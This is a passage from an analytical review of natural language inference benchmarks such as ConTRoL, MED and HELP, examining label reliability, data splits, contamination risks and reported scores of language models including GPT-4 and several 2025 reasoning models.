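Some of BART's errors were not caused by truncation. One short passage describes a robbery at the only bank in Tuisdale and gives details about customers, shots and a getaway car. The hypothesis is that Tuisdale's "other bank" gave customers emergency access to cash. This is a contradiction because there is no other bank, but BART answered "neutral". Liu and colleagues give the item as an example of information integration, but the answer depends on the word "only" in the first sentence and on noticing that the hypothesis presupposes a second bank. This would probably count as factivity in TaxiNLI, and a pair of single sentences could test it just as well, since the rest of the passage mainly adds distraction.

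### Can a model answer without the passage?

Liu and colleagues also trained three of the models on the hypothesis alone and on the passage alone:

| Model | Hypothesis only (%) | Passage only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 33.1 | 50.6 |
| BART | 43.4 | 35.9 | 56.3 |
| Longformer | 44.2 | 38.6 | 49.9 |

The ConTRoL paper concludes that its dataset has no significant biases of this kind, and credits the expert-written questions. Its evidence is that models did worse when given only one of the two texts. This shows only that the second text helped. A dataset full of cues could also pass this test, as MNLI easily would.

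Longformer's accuracy rose by less than six points when it was given the passage as well as the hypothesis, so most of its correct answers may not have depended on the passage.

However, the cues in the hypotheses look weak. Liu and colleagues compare BERT's score with random guessing (33%), but the right baseline is always answering "neutral", which scores 40.7%. Longformer's hypothesis-only score is 3.5 points higher than that, or 28 items, which is only just more than chance would easily produce. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues doubled the majority baseline. Exam questions seem to reveal less about the answer than sentences that crowd workers wrote on request.

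These scores don't rule out stronger cues, though. The training set has fewer than 7,000 pairs, compared with several hundred thousand in SNLI and MNLI. BERT's hypothesis-only score was below the majority baseline, so it hadn't learned to choose the most common label. A better model, or one with more training data, might find patterns that these three missed.

### Do the same passages occur in training and test data?

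ConTRoL has about four hypotheses per passage, so it matters how the researchers divided the data. They report only a random split into training, development and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. If they assigned each passage-hypothesis pair separately, nearly every test item would share its passage with a training item. For a test item whose passage has four hypotheses, the chance that the other three all fall outside the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A model could then learn facts about a test passage from its other hypotheses and their labels.

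Two details suggest that the researchers put all the pairs from a passage in the same set. First, the test set has 804 pairs, though a tenth of the 8,325 pairs would be 832 or 833. A gap of that size is unsurprising if they divided the data by passage, because passages have different numbers of hypotheses. Second, on Hugging Face's *ConTRoL-nli* page, the test file is 2.45 MB and the development file is 1.68 MB. If both contain about 800 pairs, the test passages are on average over 40% longer. Two random samples of 800 pairs would rarely differ that much, but two samples of fewer than 200 passages might.

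This evidence is indirect, and the uploaded files may not follow the original split. Anyone planning to train on ConTRoL can settle this by checking whether any passage occurs in more than one file.

### What can ConTRoL isolate?

ConTRoL tests several hypotheses against the same passage. These can have different labels, as in the television example, so a model can't get them all right by reacting only to the passage's topic or style. Researchers could make the test stricter by giving credit only when a model labels every hypothesis on a passage correctly. A model that guessed at random among the three labels would then get credit for a passage with four hypotheses about once in 81 attempts.

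But ConTRoL doesn't fix an operator, as MED does, or an edit, as ConjNLI does. The hypotheses on a passage differ in many ways at once, and the items have no counterpart in which one change reverses the answer. Such counterparts would be easy to write for some passages. Suppose that eight of the ten television shows had remained on the air, instead of seven, and that five were still sitcoms:

- Only two shows were cancelled, and both could have been news-magazine shows. The hypothesis that a drama was cancelled changes from entailment to neutral.
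- Three of the remaining shows were not sitcoms, and at most two were news-magazine shows, so at least one drama remained. The hypothesis that no drama remained is now a real contradiction.

A model would change its first answer if it had worked out the numbers, but not if it had merely associated "cancelled" with "drama". We can't tell from ConTRoL's scores which of these a model did, so a high score is better evidence that it can handle this kind of exam than that it has any particular ability.

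### Later use in testing and training

Researchers have mostly used ConTRoL as one of several tests of reasoning. *GLoRE* (2023), a collection of logical reasoning tests for language models, uses only the ConTRoL items marked as logical reasoning, so its results on them depend on the hand sorting, which includes unexplained double counting. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists ConTRoL as an inference benchmark alongside others built from formal rules.

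ConTRoL is easy to obtain for training, but it is small. The tasksource collection on Hugging Face includes it with separate training, development and test files, and LogiTorch, a software library for work on logical reasoning, downloads it automatically. Its questions come from public practice sites, some of which print the answers and explanations. Large language models may have seen some of the test items during pretraining, even if no one trained them on ConTRoL itself.

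Developers of reasoning models need many problems with reliable answers and adjustable difficulty, which exams don't supply. He, Rong and colleagues (2025) cite the ConTRoL paper in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, but they train on LogicTree, a dataset they generated from seven rules of inference. A program sets the number of nested reasoning steps, from one to eight, and fills each logical structure with five different sets of sentences. Training on LogicTree raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 13% to 60%.

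They also dropped the third label. In their view, an "uncertain" option inflates accuracy because models can fall back on it, as BART may have done on ConTRoL. Removing the option also has a drawback, because models could still answer "unknown", which counted as wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini did this so often that it averaged only 26%, although its other answers were more reliable than those of any other model in the comparison.

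Because the number of steps in each problem is known, He and colleagues could measure how accuracy changes with it. Qwen3-235B, the best of the models without this training, solved 96% of the one-step problems, 46% of those with five steps and 7% of those with eight. Nobody has counted the steps in ConTRoL's items, so someone would have to work through each passage by hand before making a similar measurement there.

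## Are the answers marked correct really correct?

The gold label in ConTRoL's television example seems to be a plain mistake, and probably not the only one in that dataset. Doubtful labels in the more tightly controlled datasets often arise because strict logic and ordinary reading give different answers, and whoever built the dataset had to choose one.

### How often workers agreed with the rule in MED

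For each new phrase that MED's crowd workers wrote, three other workers chose between entailment, non-entailment and "unnatural", which covered sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. One writer, for instance, had changed "Tom doesn't live in Boston" to "Tom doesn't live in yes". Yanaka and colleagues then counted how many of the three answers matched the label that follows from monotonicity:

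| Workers who chose the rule's label | Upward pairs | Downward pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,069 (14.9%) | 2,285 (28.0%) | 3,354 (21.9%) |
| Two | 1,814 (25.3%) | 2,301 (28.2%) | 4,115 (26.8%) |
| One | 2,295 (32.0%) | 1,915 (23.5%) | 4,210 (27.5%) |
| None | 1,998 (27.8%) | 1,652 (20.3%) | 3,650 (23.8%) |

The percentages here are shares of each column, calculated from the paper's counts because some of the printed percentages can't be right. The paper gives 37.8% for all pairs in the last row, which would bring the total to 114%. The counts add up to 15,329, ten fewer than the 15,339 pairs the workers judged.

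Overall, workers' answers matched the rule only 49% of the time. If the matches had been unrelated to the content of the pairs, all three workers would have agreed with the rule on about one pair in eight, and none would have agreed with it on another one in eight. Both happened nearly twice as often. So some pairs were clear to almost everyone, while on others people consistently gave a different answer from the rule. The paper doesn't report how many of those answers were "unnatural", so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about logic and how much was about bad English.

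Agreement was lower on upward pairs, which is surprising if downward inferences are harder. At this stage, every upward pair was an invalid inference, such as from "There is a cat on the chair" to "There is a cat sleeping on the chair", and every downward pair was valid. The workers may have been more willing to accept a hypothesis than to reject it.

The researchers kept only the pairs for which a rule and three people independently arrived at the same answer, so the labels are fairly reliable. Doubtful labels are therefore unlikely to explain why BERT got most of MED's downward items wrong.

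The filter also removed the pairs that people found difficult, the unnatural ones, and any on which English speakers don't follow the rule. MED's crowdsourced part therefore can't show how well the rule describes ordinary judgements. A high score on MED also doesn't guarantee equal success on the sentences that confused the workers.

### Labels that no worker checked

Some of MED's labels have less support than the filter suggests. In the crowdsourced part, the 323 upward entailments and 979 downward non-entailments (about a third of the items) can only have come from swapping premise and hypothesis after workers had judged the pairs. Yanaka and colleagues checked whether each pair could be swapped, but they don't report showing the swapped pairs to workers.

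When the premise and hypothesis are swapped, changing the label from entailment to non-entailment is fairly safe, as long as the two phrases aren't synonyms. The opposite change is riskier. One MED item has the premise "He approached the boy reading a magazine", the hypothesis "He approached the boy reading a book" and the gold label entailment. Before the swap, the workers would have been right to reject the inference from "book" to "magazine" whether or not a magazine is a kind of book. After the swap, the entailment label is correct only if a magazine is a kind of book, which many people would deny.

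Another swapped item has the premise "You don't like love stories and sad endings" and the hypothesis "You don't like love stories". The gold label is non-entailment, because in logic "not (A and B)" can be true when only B is false. Many English speakers would understand the premise to mean that you like neither, which entails the hypothesis.

The items from linguistics publications and older test sets didn't go through the workers, so their labels depend on the judgement of the semanticists who wrote them.

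### Unnatural sentences in HELP

HELP had no such filter. Yanaka and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen pairs and found 146 (29%) of them unnatural. If the sample is representative, HELP has more than 10,000 unnatural pairs.

One WordNet replacement turned "You have no driving experience" into the premise "You have no driving happening". The researchers still kept such pairs because HELP was meant for training.

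The researchers checked only how natural the pairs were, and an unnatural sentence can still have the right label. In this example, though, the label is also doubtful. An experience can be a kind of happening, but driving experience is a skill built up over time. Someone with no "driving happening" today might have driven for years, so the hypothesis doesn't clearly follow. The share of wrong labels in HELP is unknown and may well be lower than 29%.

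### What the two experts agreed on in ConjNLI

ConjNLI's two expert annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 before they discussed their disagreements, far above the 0.226 for TaxiNLI's reasoning types. If both used the three labels about as often as they occur in the finished dataset, they gave the same answer on roughly 89% of pairs. Saha and colleagues don't say how many pairs they dropped because the experts couldn't agree.

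Part of this agreement must come from shared conventions, since both experts had trained on the same examples. In one of these, the premise is "During the shootout, Willis Brooks was killed while a fourth man was seriously wounded", and the hypothesis adds that two others were killed. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention two other deaths. An untrained reader might take "a fourth man" as a sign that the first three had all died. Experts who have learned to ignore that suggestion will agree with each other, but other readers may disagree.

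The label for the "9 minutes and 9 seconds" pair also depends on a convention. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that "9 minutes" can be an approximation, and on that reading the pair is an entailment, not a contradiction. A model that answers "entailment" has therefore not necessarily misunderstood "and". The neutral label for "in 1889 or 1890" is safer because it doesn't depend on how one reads "or".

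Other labels depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event, as with the sunken boats in SNLI. Changing "War and Peace" to "War" is labeled neutral, but the sentences conflict if both are about the same 1972 appearance alongside Anthony Hopkins. Shortening an album title to "Now" is labeled a contradiction, so the experts seem to have decided case by case how much to assume the two sentences have in common.

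### How well people make these inferences

The HELP paper notes that people also find some downward inferences and inferences with "or" difficult. It cites a 2005 experiment by Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik in which participants judged whether arguments with two quantifiers were valid. Sippel and Szymanik (2018) reprint the results in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*. One argument of this form would be "At most two girls played against fewer than three boys. All boys were students. Therefore, at most two girls played against fewer than three students." It is valid because any girl who played against fewer than three students also played against fewer than three boys.

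The table gives the share of correct answers on valid arguments:

| First quantifier | With "more than" (%) | With "fewer than" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least | 96 | 53 |
| Every | 91 | 71 |
| Most | 91 | 62 |
| Some | 87 | 60 |
| No | 53 | 73 |
| At most | 38 | 36 |

People did well when both quantifiers were upward in the relevant position and much worse otherwise. But direction doesn't fully explain the results. "No" and "at most" both reverse the direction of "fewer than", yet people got 73% right with "no" and 36% with "at most". Sippel and Szymanik suggest that "no" and "every" are easier because they produce stronger statements. Their model, which assigns a penalty to each kind of step, fits these results closely (a correlation of 0.94), but they concede that it may look "somewhat post hoc".

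MED's item about sopranos who sang with "fewer than three of the tenors" has the same structure as the "no" and "fewer than" argument. If people find it about as hard, roughly a quarter would miss an inference that MED counts as valid. For the two "at most" arguments, a majority vote would produce the wrong gold label.

People also accept inferences that are invalid. In *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree gave 28 students short stories with a sentence such as "Almost no campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold". They asked whether it would be reasonable to say that almost no campers had caught a cold. The students said yes to 87% of valid inferences like this one, but also to 42% of invalid ones, such as the inference from "Almost every camper has had a sunburn or caught a cold" to "almost every camper has caught a cold".

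The students wrongly said yes to simple control questions only 5% of the time, so they weren't accepting everything, though asking what is "reasonable" may invite a loose answer. The results fit the pattern among MED's workers, who agreed with the rule more often when the inference was valid. MED also includes items from this study. These weren't filtered like the crowdsourced part, so many people would probably get some of them wrong.

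Adding "ever" to the first sentence didn't help, even though "ever" is a negative polarity item and so a clue that the position is downward. The students accepted 87% of the valid inferences with or without such an item. In a second experiment, which measured reading times, people read the conclusion more slowly when the earlier sentence contained "ever".

### "I saw a dog, so I saw a dog or a cat"

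Some valid inferences sound wrong even to people who understand them. Yanaka and colleagues give the example of inferring "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes" from "I saw a dog". They use it to explain why downward inferences are rare in ordinary text, but it is an upward inference. It instead illustrates people's resistance to inferences that add an alternative with "or".

Cruz, Over and Oaksford (2017), in *The elusive oddness of or-introduction*, trace this resistance to the rules of conversation. A speaker who knows that it was a dog should say so. Saying "a dog or a cat" suggests that the speaker isn't sure, which makes the conclusion misleading but not false.

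Cruz and colleagues tested this by asking 112 people how likely the conclusion was, given that the premise was 100%, 80% or 60% likely. Asking people about their own beliefs should remove most of the worry about misleading a listener. The average answer was 75% for inferences from A to "A or B" and 78% for inferences from "A and B" to A, which hardly anyone finds odd. The difference was not statistically significant. For two inferences that the researchers consider invalid, the averages were 60% and 38%.

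They also argue that rejecting the step would be inconsistent. Suppose that a match is off if it rains or snows, and it is raining. People readily conclude that the match is off, which seems to require going from "it is raining" to "it is raining or snowing". The step from a kind of thing to a broader category is similar: "There is tea, so there is a hot drink" sounds fine, although "a hot drink" means tea, coffee or something similar. If a dataset accepted the inference about tea but rejected the one about rain, its rule would be hard to state.

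This is a good defence of strict labels for HELP and MED, which test whether a hypothesis must be true. But a model that labels the dog inference wrong hasn't necessarily misinterpreted "or". It may have learned what people find reasonable to say.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Much of the disagreement between annotators is systematic, though researchers used to treat it mostly as noise. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, by Nan-Jiang Jiang and Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, identifies ten sources of disagreement in a sample of MNLI items. Some lie in the sentences, some in vague instructions and some in the annotators' habits.

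Most of their sample comes from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people relabelled MNLI items where only three of the original five annotators had agreed. One premise says that "some of the most authentic" papyrus is sold at a village in Cairo, and the hypothesis says the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. Of the 100, 41 chose contradiction and 39 neutral. "Some" suggests "not all", which would mean that authentic papyrus is also sold elsewhere, but a reader doesn't have to accept that suggestion.

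Asking more people can also change the answer. Three of the original five annotators said "Nothing changed" contradicts the question "What changed?", but 76 of the 100 people called the pair neutral. The most popular label changed in three of the ten examples that illustrate the sources of disagreement. In four others, more than 80 of the 100 chose the original label, so a three-to-two split doesn't always mean an item is ambiguous.

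Annotators tend to ignore small additions to a hypothesis. In one example, the premise was that 58% of a company's hospital beds were empty, and the hypothesis added "said the report". Of 100 people, 97 chose entailment, although there was no report in the premise. Many of MED's upward pairs also add a detail to the hypothesis, and workers who overlooked it would have disagreed with the rule.

Agreement on a label can also hide differences in reasoning. *LiTEx* covers 1,002 SNLI items, each with three written explanations, and for 61% of the items the explanations included more than one type of reasoning. However, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out, the people who wrote the explanations had not chosen the labels. The 61% therefore shows that a label can often be justified in different ways, but not how the original annotators reached it.

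### One gold label or several?

With a single strict label, anyone can check an answer against a definition, and a wrong answer isn't accepted just because many people give it. Some uses of NLI also require one answer. Jiang and de Marneffe give the example of fact-checking, where someone must decide whether a statement is disinformation.

Recording several answers makes more sense when a sentence has several meanings. The items about "9 minutes" and "love stories and sad endings" could each have one label per reading, like the template-generated "or" sentences from Jeretič and colleagues, which have separate labels for the logical and everyday readings. A model would then get credit for either reading, or researchers could tell it which one to use. Jiang and de Marneffe trained models to predict every label that might fit an item. These models recovered more of the possible interpretations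 than models trained with a fourth label for "complicated" items.

Accepting a second label as correct may reward an error. A valid argument with "at most" does not become ambiguous just because most people reject it. To tell errors from ambiguity, researchers need to know why people chose their labels.

VariErrNLI, a dataset of about 500 MNLI items, provides that information. As *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes, four annotators first gave each item one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each label. They then judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A similar second round on the 3,650 MED pairs where no worker chose the rule's label could separate bad sentences, misread quantifiers and cases where English doesn't follow the rule. The published counts combine all three.

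## How do recent language models score on these datasets?

In spring 2023, Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on all five datasets, and on MNLI for comparison. Each prompt listed the three labels and included one worked example. The researchers also typed about 100 items from each dataset into GPT-4's chat window.

In the table, "one label" is the score for always choosing the most common label. For HELP it must be at least 50%, because HELP has only two labels.

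| Dataset | One label (%) | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4, typed sample (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | At least 50 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 81 |
| MED | 50.4 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 91 |
| ConjNLI (development set) | 45.1 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 72.7 | 61.0 | 89 |
| TaxiNLI | About 35 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 75.5 | 97 |
| ConTRoL | 40.7 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 87 |
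| MNLI | About 35 | 90.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 98 |

GPT-4 did best on MED, where it got about 569 of the 5,382 items wrong. Even if all of those errors were on downward items, it would have got 82.6% of the downward items right. BERT got 22.8% of them right after training on MNLI, and 70.3% with HELP added. If GPT-4's score is reliable, it largely avoided BERT's error of treating every position as upward.

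In the full run on ConjNLI, GPT-4 scored 72.7%, higher than the 69.2% that RoBERTa reached on the same items after training on rule-labelled pairs. On the typed sample, GPT-4 had seemed no better than the RoBERTa models of 2020. The rules used to label those training pairs are right only about 70% of the time, so GPT-4 probably recognised some cases that the rules miss. The paper doesn't give separate scores for "and", "or" and "but", so we don't know whether GPT-4 still confused "or" with "and".

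On ConTRoL, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both scored below the 61.0% that a fine-tuned BART reached in 2020. ChatGPT answered about 16 more of the 805 items correctly than GPT-4 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the human scores look too high. Crowd workers scored about 92% on MNLI, not 98%, and TaxiNLI's trained annotators matched the gold labels only 86.7% of the time.

### How much the prompt matters

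GPT-4 scored 64.1% on MNLI, 20 points below BERT, but this gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at inference in English. BERT had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples how MNLI's annotators distinguish neutral from contradiction, while GPT-4 had one example in its prompt. Any answers GPT-4 gave outside the three labels presumably also counted as wrong.

The typed samples suggest how unstable the scores are. Compared with the full runs, GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on the MED sample and 12 points lower on the ConjNLI sample, but 15 points higher on the TaxiNLI sample. Three differences that large would rarely occur by chance with samples of about 100 items, although the researchers may not have picked the items at random.

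The MED score is also hard to reconcile with the results of Basmov and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 no worked example. On their 200 MED items, the March 2023 version scored below 79% overall and the June version no more than 63%. If GPT-4's true score on MED was nearer to the 75.8% from the typed sample, the lowest score it could have had on downward items falls from 82.6% to about 60%. That is still far above BERT's score before training on HELP, but no longer clearly above BERT's score after it.

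Other evaluations on MNLI found similar effects. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports 69.0% for gpt-3.5-turbo on a sample of MNLI, without worked examples. Liu and colleagues got 55.4% from a model of the same name with a worked example. In the *Capability Analysis*, one worked example raised the score of code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, from 48.4% to 72.7%. The model can't have learned much about inference from a single example, so it must mainly have learned what kind of answer to give.

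Training on similar tasks can matter even more. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes a Chinese-English language model whose training included several NLI datasets, but not MNLI. It scored 85.7% on MNLI. BLOOM and OPT, two larger models without such training, scored 35.5% and 36.0%, about what a model would score by always giving the same label. The researchers warn that this isn't an ordinary test of how models do without training on a task, since their model had already been trained on this type of task.

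Small score differences between datasets are weak evidence that one is harder than another. TaxiNLI, for example, consists of ordinary MNLI items that Joshi and colleagues didn't select for logic. GPT-4 scored four points lower on it than on MNLI, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of logical reasoning, but ChatGPT scored two points higher.

### What reasoning models scored in 2025

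Some of the same researchers later included HELP, TaxiNLI and ConTRoL in *GLoRE*, a collection of 12 datasets. The April 2025 version has results for three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 mini, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B had the highest average across the 12 datasets at 79.0%, compared with 75.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 66.3% for GPT-4.

QwQ-32B scored 82.0% on TaxiNLI and DeepSeek R1 scored 78.4% on ConTRoL, each 22 points more than GPT-4. DeepSeek R1 still scored about nine points less than the people in the original ConTRoL study. Some of that gap may come from wrong gold labels, like the one in the television example.

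QwQ-32B's score on TaxiNLI is still about ten points below RoBERTa-large's 2020 score on MNLI's development data. Again, this doesn't mean that RoBERTa reasons better. RoBERTa learned the conventions of MNLI's annotators through fine-tuning, and probably the dataset's surface cues as well. QwQ-32B didn't have that advantage unless its training data included MNLI.

GLoRE describes its ConTRoL items as the logical reasoning portion of the dataset, but it lists 805 of them. The original test set has 804 items, of which only 36.2%, or about 291, are labeled logical. ChatGPT's score in GLoRE is also identical to its 2023 score on the whole test set. GLoRE's ConTRoL results therefore almost certainly cover all types of reasoning, so the doubtful sorting of items into types doesn't affect them.

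A more serious problem is that the older and newer models may have been given different prompts. The paper calls its main results "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompts, but its scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 match those from 2023, when every prompt had one. In a separate experiment in the same paper, five examples raised GPT-4's average from 66.3% to 75.8%, slightly above DeepSeek R1's average without any. The paper says this gain reflects "statistical adaptation rather than true reasoning", but the examples could also simply have given GPT-4 a better idea of what each dataset counts as neutral.

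At least one baseline score looks like a copying mistake. The paper reports that RoBERTa scored 90.02% on NaN-NLI, a 259-item negation test, and suggests that RoBERTa may have learned superficial patterns. But no whole number of correct answers out of 259 comes to 90.02%, which is also RoBERTa's MNLI score in the 2023 paper.

GLoRE leaves out MED and ConjNLI. A score on MED would help explain why the three reasoning models did much worse on HELP than on most of the other datasets.

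### Why do scores on HELP stay low?

On HELP, o1 mini scored 63.7%, DeepSeek R1 62.1% and QwQ-32B 61.5%. All three did better than GPT-4, which scored 46.0%, but always giving the more common label would score at least 50%. The GLoRE paper concludes that even the best models struggle with monotonicity and negation.

GPT-4's other results don't fit this explanation well. MED tests the same kind of reasoning as HELP and takes its sentences from the same source, and GPT-4 scored 89.4% on it. Even the lower estimates for MED are well above 46.0%. GPT-4 also scored 75.4% on FraCaS, which has many quantifier problems, and outscored the reasoning models that beat it on HELP.

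RoBERTa's 39.5% on HELP is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the test. Liu and colleagues say they fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset's training set. HELP consists of a single training file, which they also used for testing. A model fine-tuned on those pairs should easily score above 50%, since it could do so by learning which label is more common. ModernBERT, a similar model, scored 96% on HELP after training on data that included HELP.

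Training only on MNLI could explain RoBERTa's 39.5% on HELP, since such a model would tend to get HELP's many downward inferences wrong, but it wouldn't explain the 49.9% that the paper reports on TaxiNLI. TaxiNLI consists of MNLI items, so the model would have scored about 90% on it. The researchers may have matched labels to answers incorrectly, or trained the baselines differently from how they describe.

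Three features of HELP could lower the scores of language models as well:

- **The number of labels.** HELP has only entailment and neutral, but GLoRE lists it with three labels, and the 2023 prompts offered all three. Any answer of "contradiction" is wrong on HELP. On MED, where non-entailment covers both neutral and contradiction, the same answer could count as right. About half of HELP's pairs are neutral, so a model that recognised every entailment and called everything else a contradiction would score only about 50%, although it had judged correctly what follows from what.
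- **The sentences.** Yanaka and colleagues found 29% of a sample unnatural. One pair that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate HELP has the premise "Tom said that neither parents had ever been to Boston", which isn't grammatical.
- **The labels themselves.** No person checked each one, so some may be wrong.

Unnatural sentences can't explain all of the reasoning models' errors. A model that got every natural pair right would score about 85% if it guessed on the unnatural pairs, and about 71% if it got them all wrong. The reasoning models scored well below 71%, so they must also have missed many natural pairs, because of wrong labels, the extra label or real errors in reasoning.

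The three reasoning models score within about two points of each other on HELP, but their scores range from 69.4% to 85.7% on the English version of LogiQA 2.0, a set of exam questions. Faulty items that limit how high any model can score on HELP would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness that all three models share. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by merging neutral and contradiction before scoring, then having people check a few hundred of the pairs that all three models got wrong. If merging removed most of the errors, the extra label would be the cause. If people agreed with the gold labels on the remaining errors, the models would have a real problem with monotonicity.

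Until someone does this, the HELP scores are poor evidence for such a problem or for the GLoRE paper's broader claim that models rely on superficial features. The paper bases that claim on models doing well on some datasets and badly on others. According to the paper, people who have mastered a reasoning pattern can apply it to other tasks. But people's average scores in the 2023 paper also vary widely, from 56% on a set of law school admission questions to 98% on MNLI.

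### Could the models have seen the answers?

All five datasets have been available online for years, so developers may have trained language models on their items, deliberately or not. A model could then repeat an answer it had seen instead of working it out. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and lists inflated scores from such contamination as one of three major problems.

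The risk is probably highest for ConTRoL, because some practice sites print answers along with the questions. TaxiNLI's sentences have been public as part of MNLI since 2017, but the search of OLMo's training text suggests that language models rarely see complete MNLI pairs. HELP and MED can be downloaded with their labels, but if models had memorised HELP, they would have scored far more than 64%.

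The GLoRE paper looks for contamination by comparing LogiQA 2.0 with LogiQA22, which uses exam questions from 2022 that weren't in the original dataset:

| Test-taker | LogiQA 2.0 (%) | LogiQA22 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 48.8 | 33.2 |
| ChatGPT | 52.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| People | 86 | 83 |

GPT-4 scores 14 points lower on the newer questions than on the older ones, which should increase concerns about leakage of the older questions. A model that had memorised some of the older answers would also do worse on new questions, and difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the drop because the newer questions are only slightly harder for people. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that GPT-4 had limited exposure to the newer questions, and say that this reduces concerns about leakage.

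But RoBERTa's score dropped even more. RoBERTa is a small model from 2019, so the online text it learned from can't have included the English questions, which didn't exist yet. Its drop probably came from differences between the newer questions and the ones it had trained on, which could have affected GPT-4 too. QwQ-32B's score didn't drop, but that model came out in 2025, when both sets of questions had been public for some time. The comparison therefore neither proves nor rules out contamination.

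ConjNLI allows a cleaner test for memorisation without new items, because its development labels are public and its test labels aren't. RoBERTa scored about the same on both sets, so if a language model did much better on the development set, it would probably have memorised the labels. Researchers could also use HELP's public code to generate new pairs from sentences outside the original data.

Some newer benchmarks restrict access instead. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces LogiEval, a set of reasoning tasks that researchers can download only after a manual review. This keeps the answers out of ordinary web crawls, but testing a commercial model still requires sending the questions to its developer's servers.

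### Results on newer tests

The best model on LogiEval scored about 80%. Different models did best on different tasks, but the questions that were hardest for QwQ-32B were also hardest for the others. LogiEval-Hard collects these questions to keep the benchmark useful as models improve. Every good model also tends to be marked wrong on questions with wrong gold labels, so the hard set may include those too and needs especially careful checking.

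The reasoning models in GLoRE date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Progress has been fast on at least one task that resembles ConTRoL. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which players read evidence and answer questions about a case. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. About half of the improvement came with the change to reasoning models, and the rest came from steady progress between releases.

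The answers were in free text, so models couldn't do well by favouring a common label. The cases were 1,900 to 4,000 words long, much longer than ConTRoL's average passage, and models did worse on the longer ones. Truncation may explain why BART struggles with long passages, but it is unlikely to explain why models that can read thousands of words at once do too. Length itself, or the number of facts to combine, may also make the task harder.

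The test set in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) is closer to HELP and MED than a detective case is, because it isolates particular inferences. It covers obligation, permission and certainty. The researchers wrote a template for each pattern of inference and filled it with everyday content, content that conflicts with common sense, and nonsense words. In one pattern, "It is obligatory to answer your question" entails "It is permitted to answer your question". Adding "not" reverses the inference, so "It is not permitted" entails "It is not obligatory". MoNLI tests the same reversal with "dog" and "animal".

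Even the best models that Ozeki and colleagues tested often gave inconsistent answers to related inferences like these. On arguments with two premises, negation affected difficulty more than validity did. Like people, the models also tended to judge an argument by whether its conclusion agreed with common sense.

These inconsistencies don't show up in an average score. A model that gets 80% of such items right could be right on four patterns out of five, or right on one version of each pattern and often wrong on its negated counterpart. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* calls accuracy insufficient partly for this reason, and lists consistency across logically equivalent inputs as an additional measure. MED and HELP would allow a similar check, because many of their items come in pairs that use the same two sentences in opposite orders. If a model got credit only for judging both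 orders correctly, one that always gave the same label would score close to zero instead of 50%.

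## When does a difference in accuracy show reasoning and not surface cues?

Always giving the more common label scores 50.4% on MED, so a model that scores 63% may seem to have learned something about quantifiers. But a rule that ignores quantifiers can reach that score too. Suppose the rule treats every position as downward, answering "entailment" if the hypothesis has the more specific phrase and "non-entailment" if it has the more general one. The counts that Yanaka and colleagues give for MED then lead to this result:

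- All 3,270 downward items come out right.
- All 1,820 upward items come out wrong.
- About half of the 292 non-monotone items, or 146, come out right. Their label is nearly always non-entailment, which is the rule's answer whenever the hypothesis is more general.

The score is (3,270 + 146) / 5,382, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that every edit makes a phrase either more general or more specific, with no swaps between synonyms such as "child" and "kid", and that the rule always identifies which correctly. It also assumes that half of the non-monotone edits make the phrase more general and half make it more specific. Otherwise, the score could be anywhere from 61% to 66%. The opposite rule, which treats every position as upward, would get about 37%.

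The six models in the MED paper that were trained only on SNLI or MNLI scored between 44.7% and 54.6%, all lower than the downward rule would have scored. A difference in overall accuracy on MED can therefore come entirely from the direction a model favours.

### Changing only the operator

Separate scores for upward and downward items can reveal that a model is following the rule, but they are less informative about models that do fairly well on both. After training on HELP, BERT got 76.0% of the upward items and 70.3% of the downward items right. If every upward item had a downward partner with the same nouns, BERT could have got both right in anywhere from 46% (76.0 + 70.3 − 100) to 70% of the pairs.

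Such partners are easy to write:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Some poodles barked | Some dogs barked | Entailment |
| No poodles barked | No dogs barked | Non-entailment |
| Some animals barked | Some dogs barked | Non-entailment |
| No animals barked | No dogs barked | Entailment |

The first two items form a matched pair, in which only the operator changes and the label changes with it. The last two form another. Simple rules score as follows on sets of this kind:

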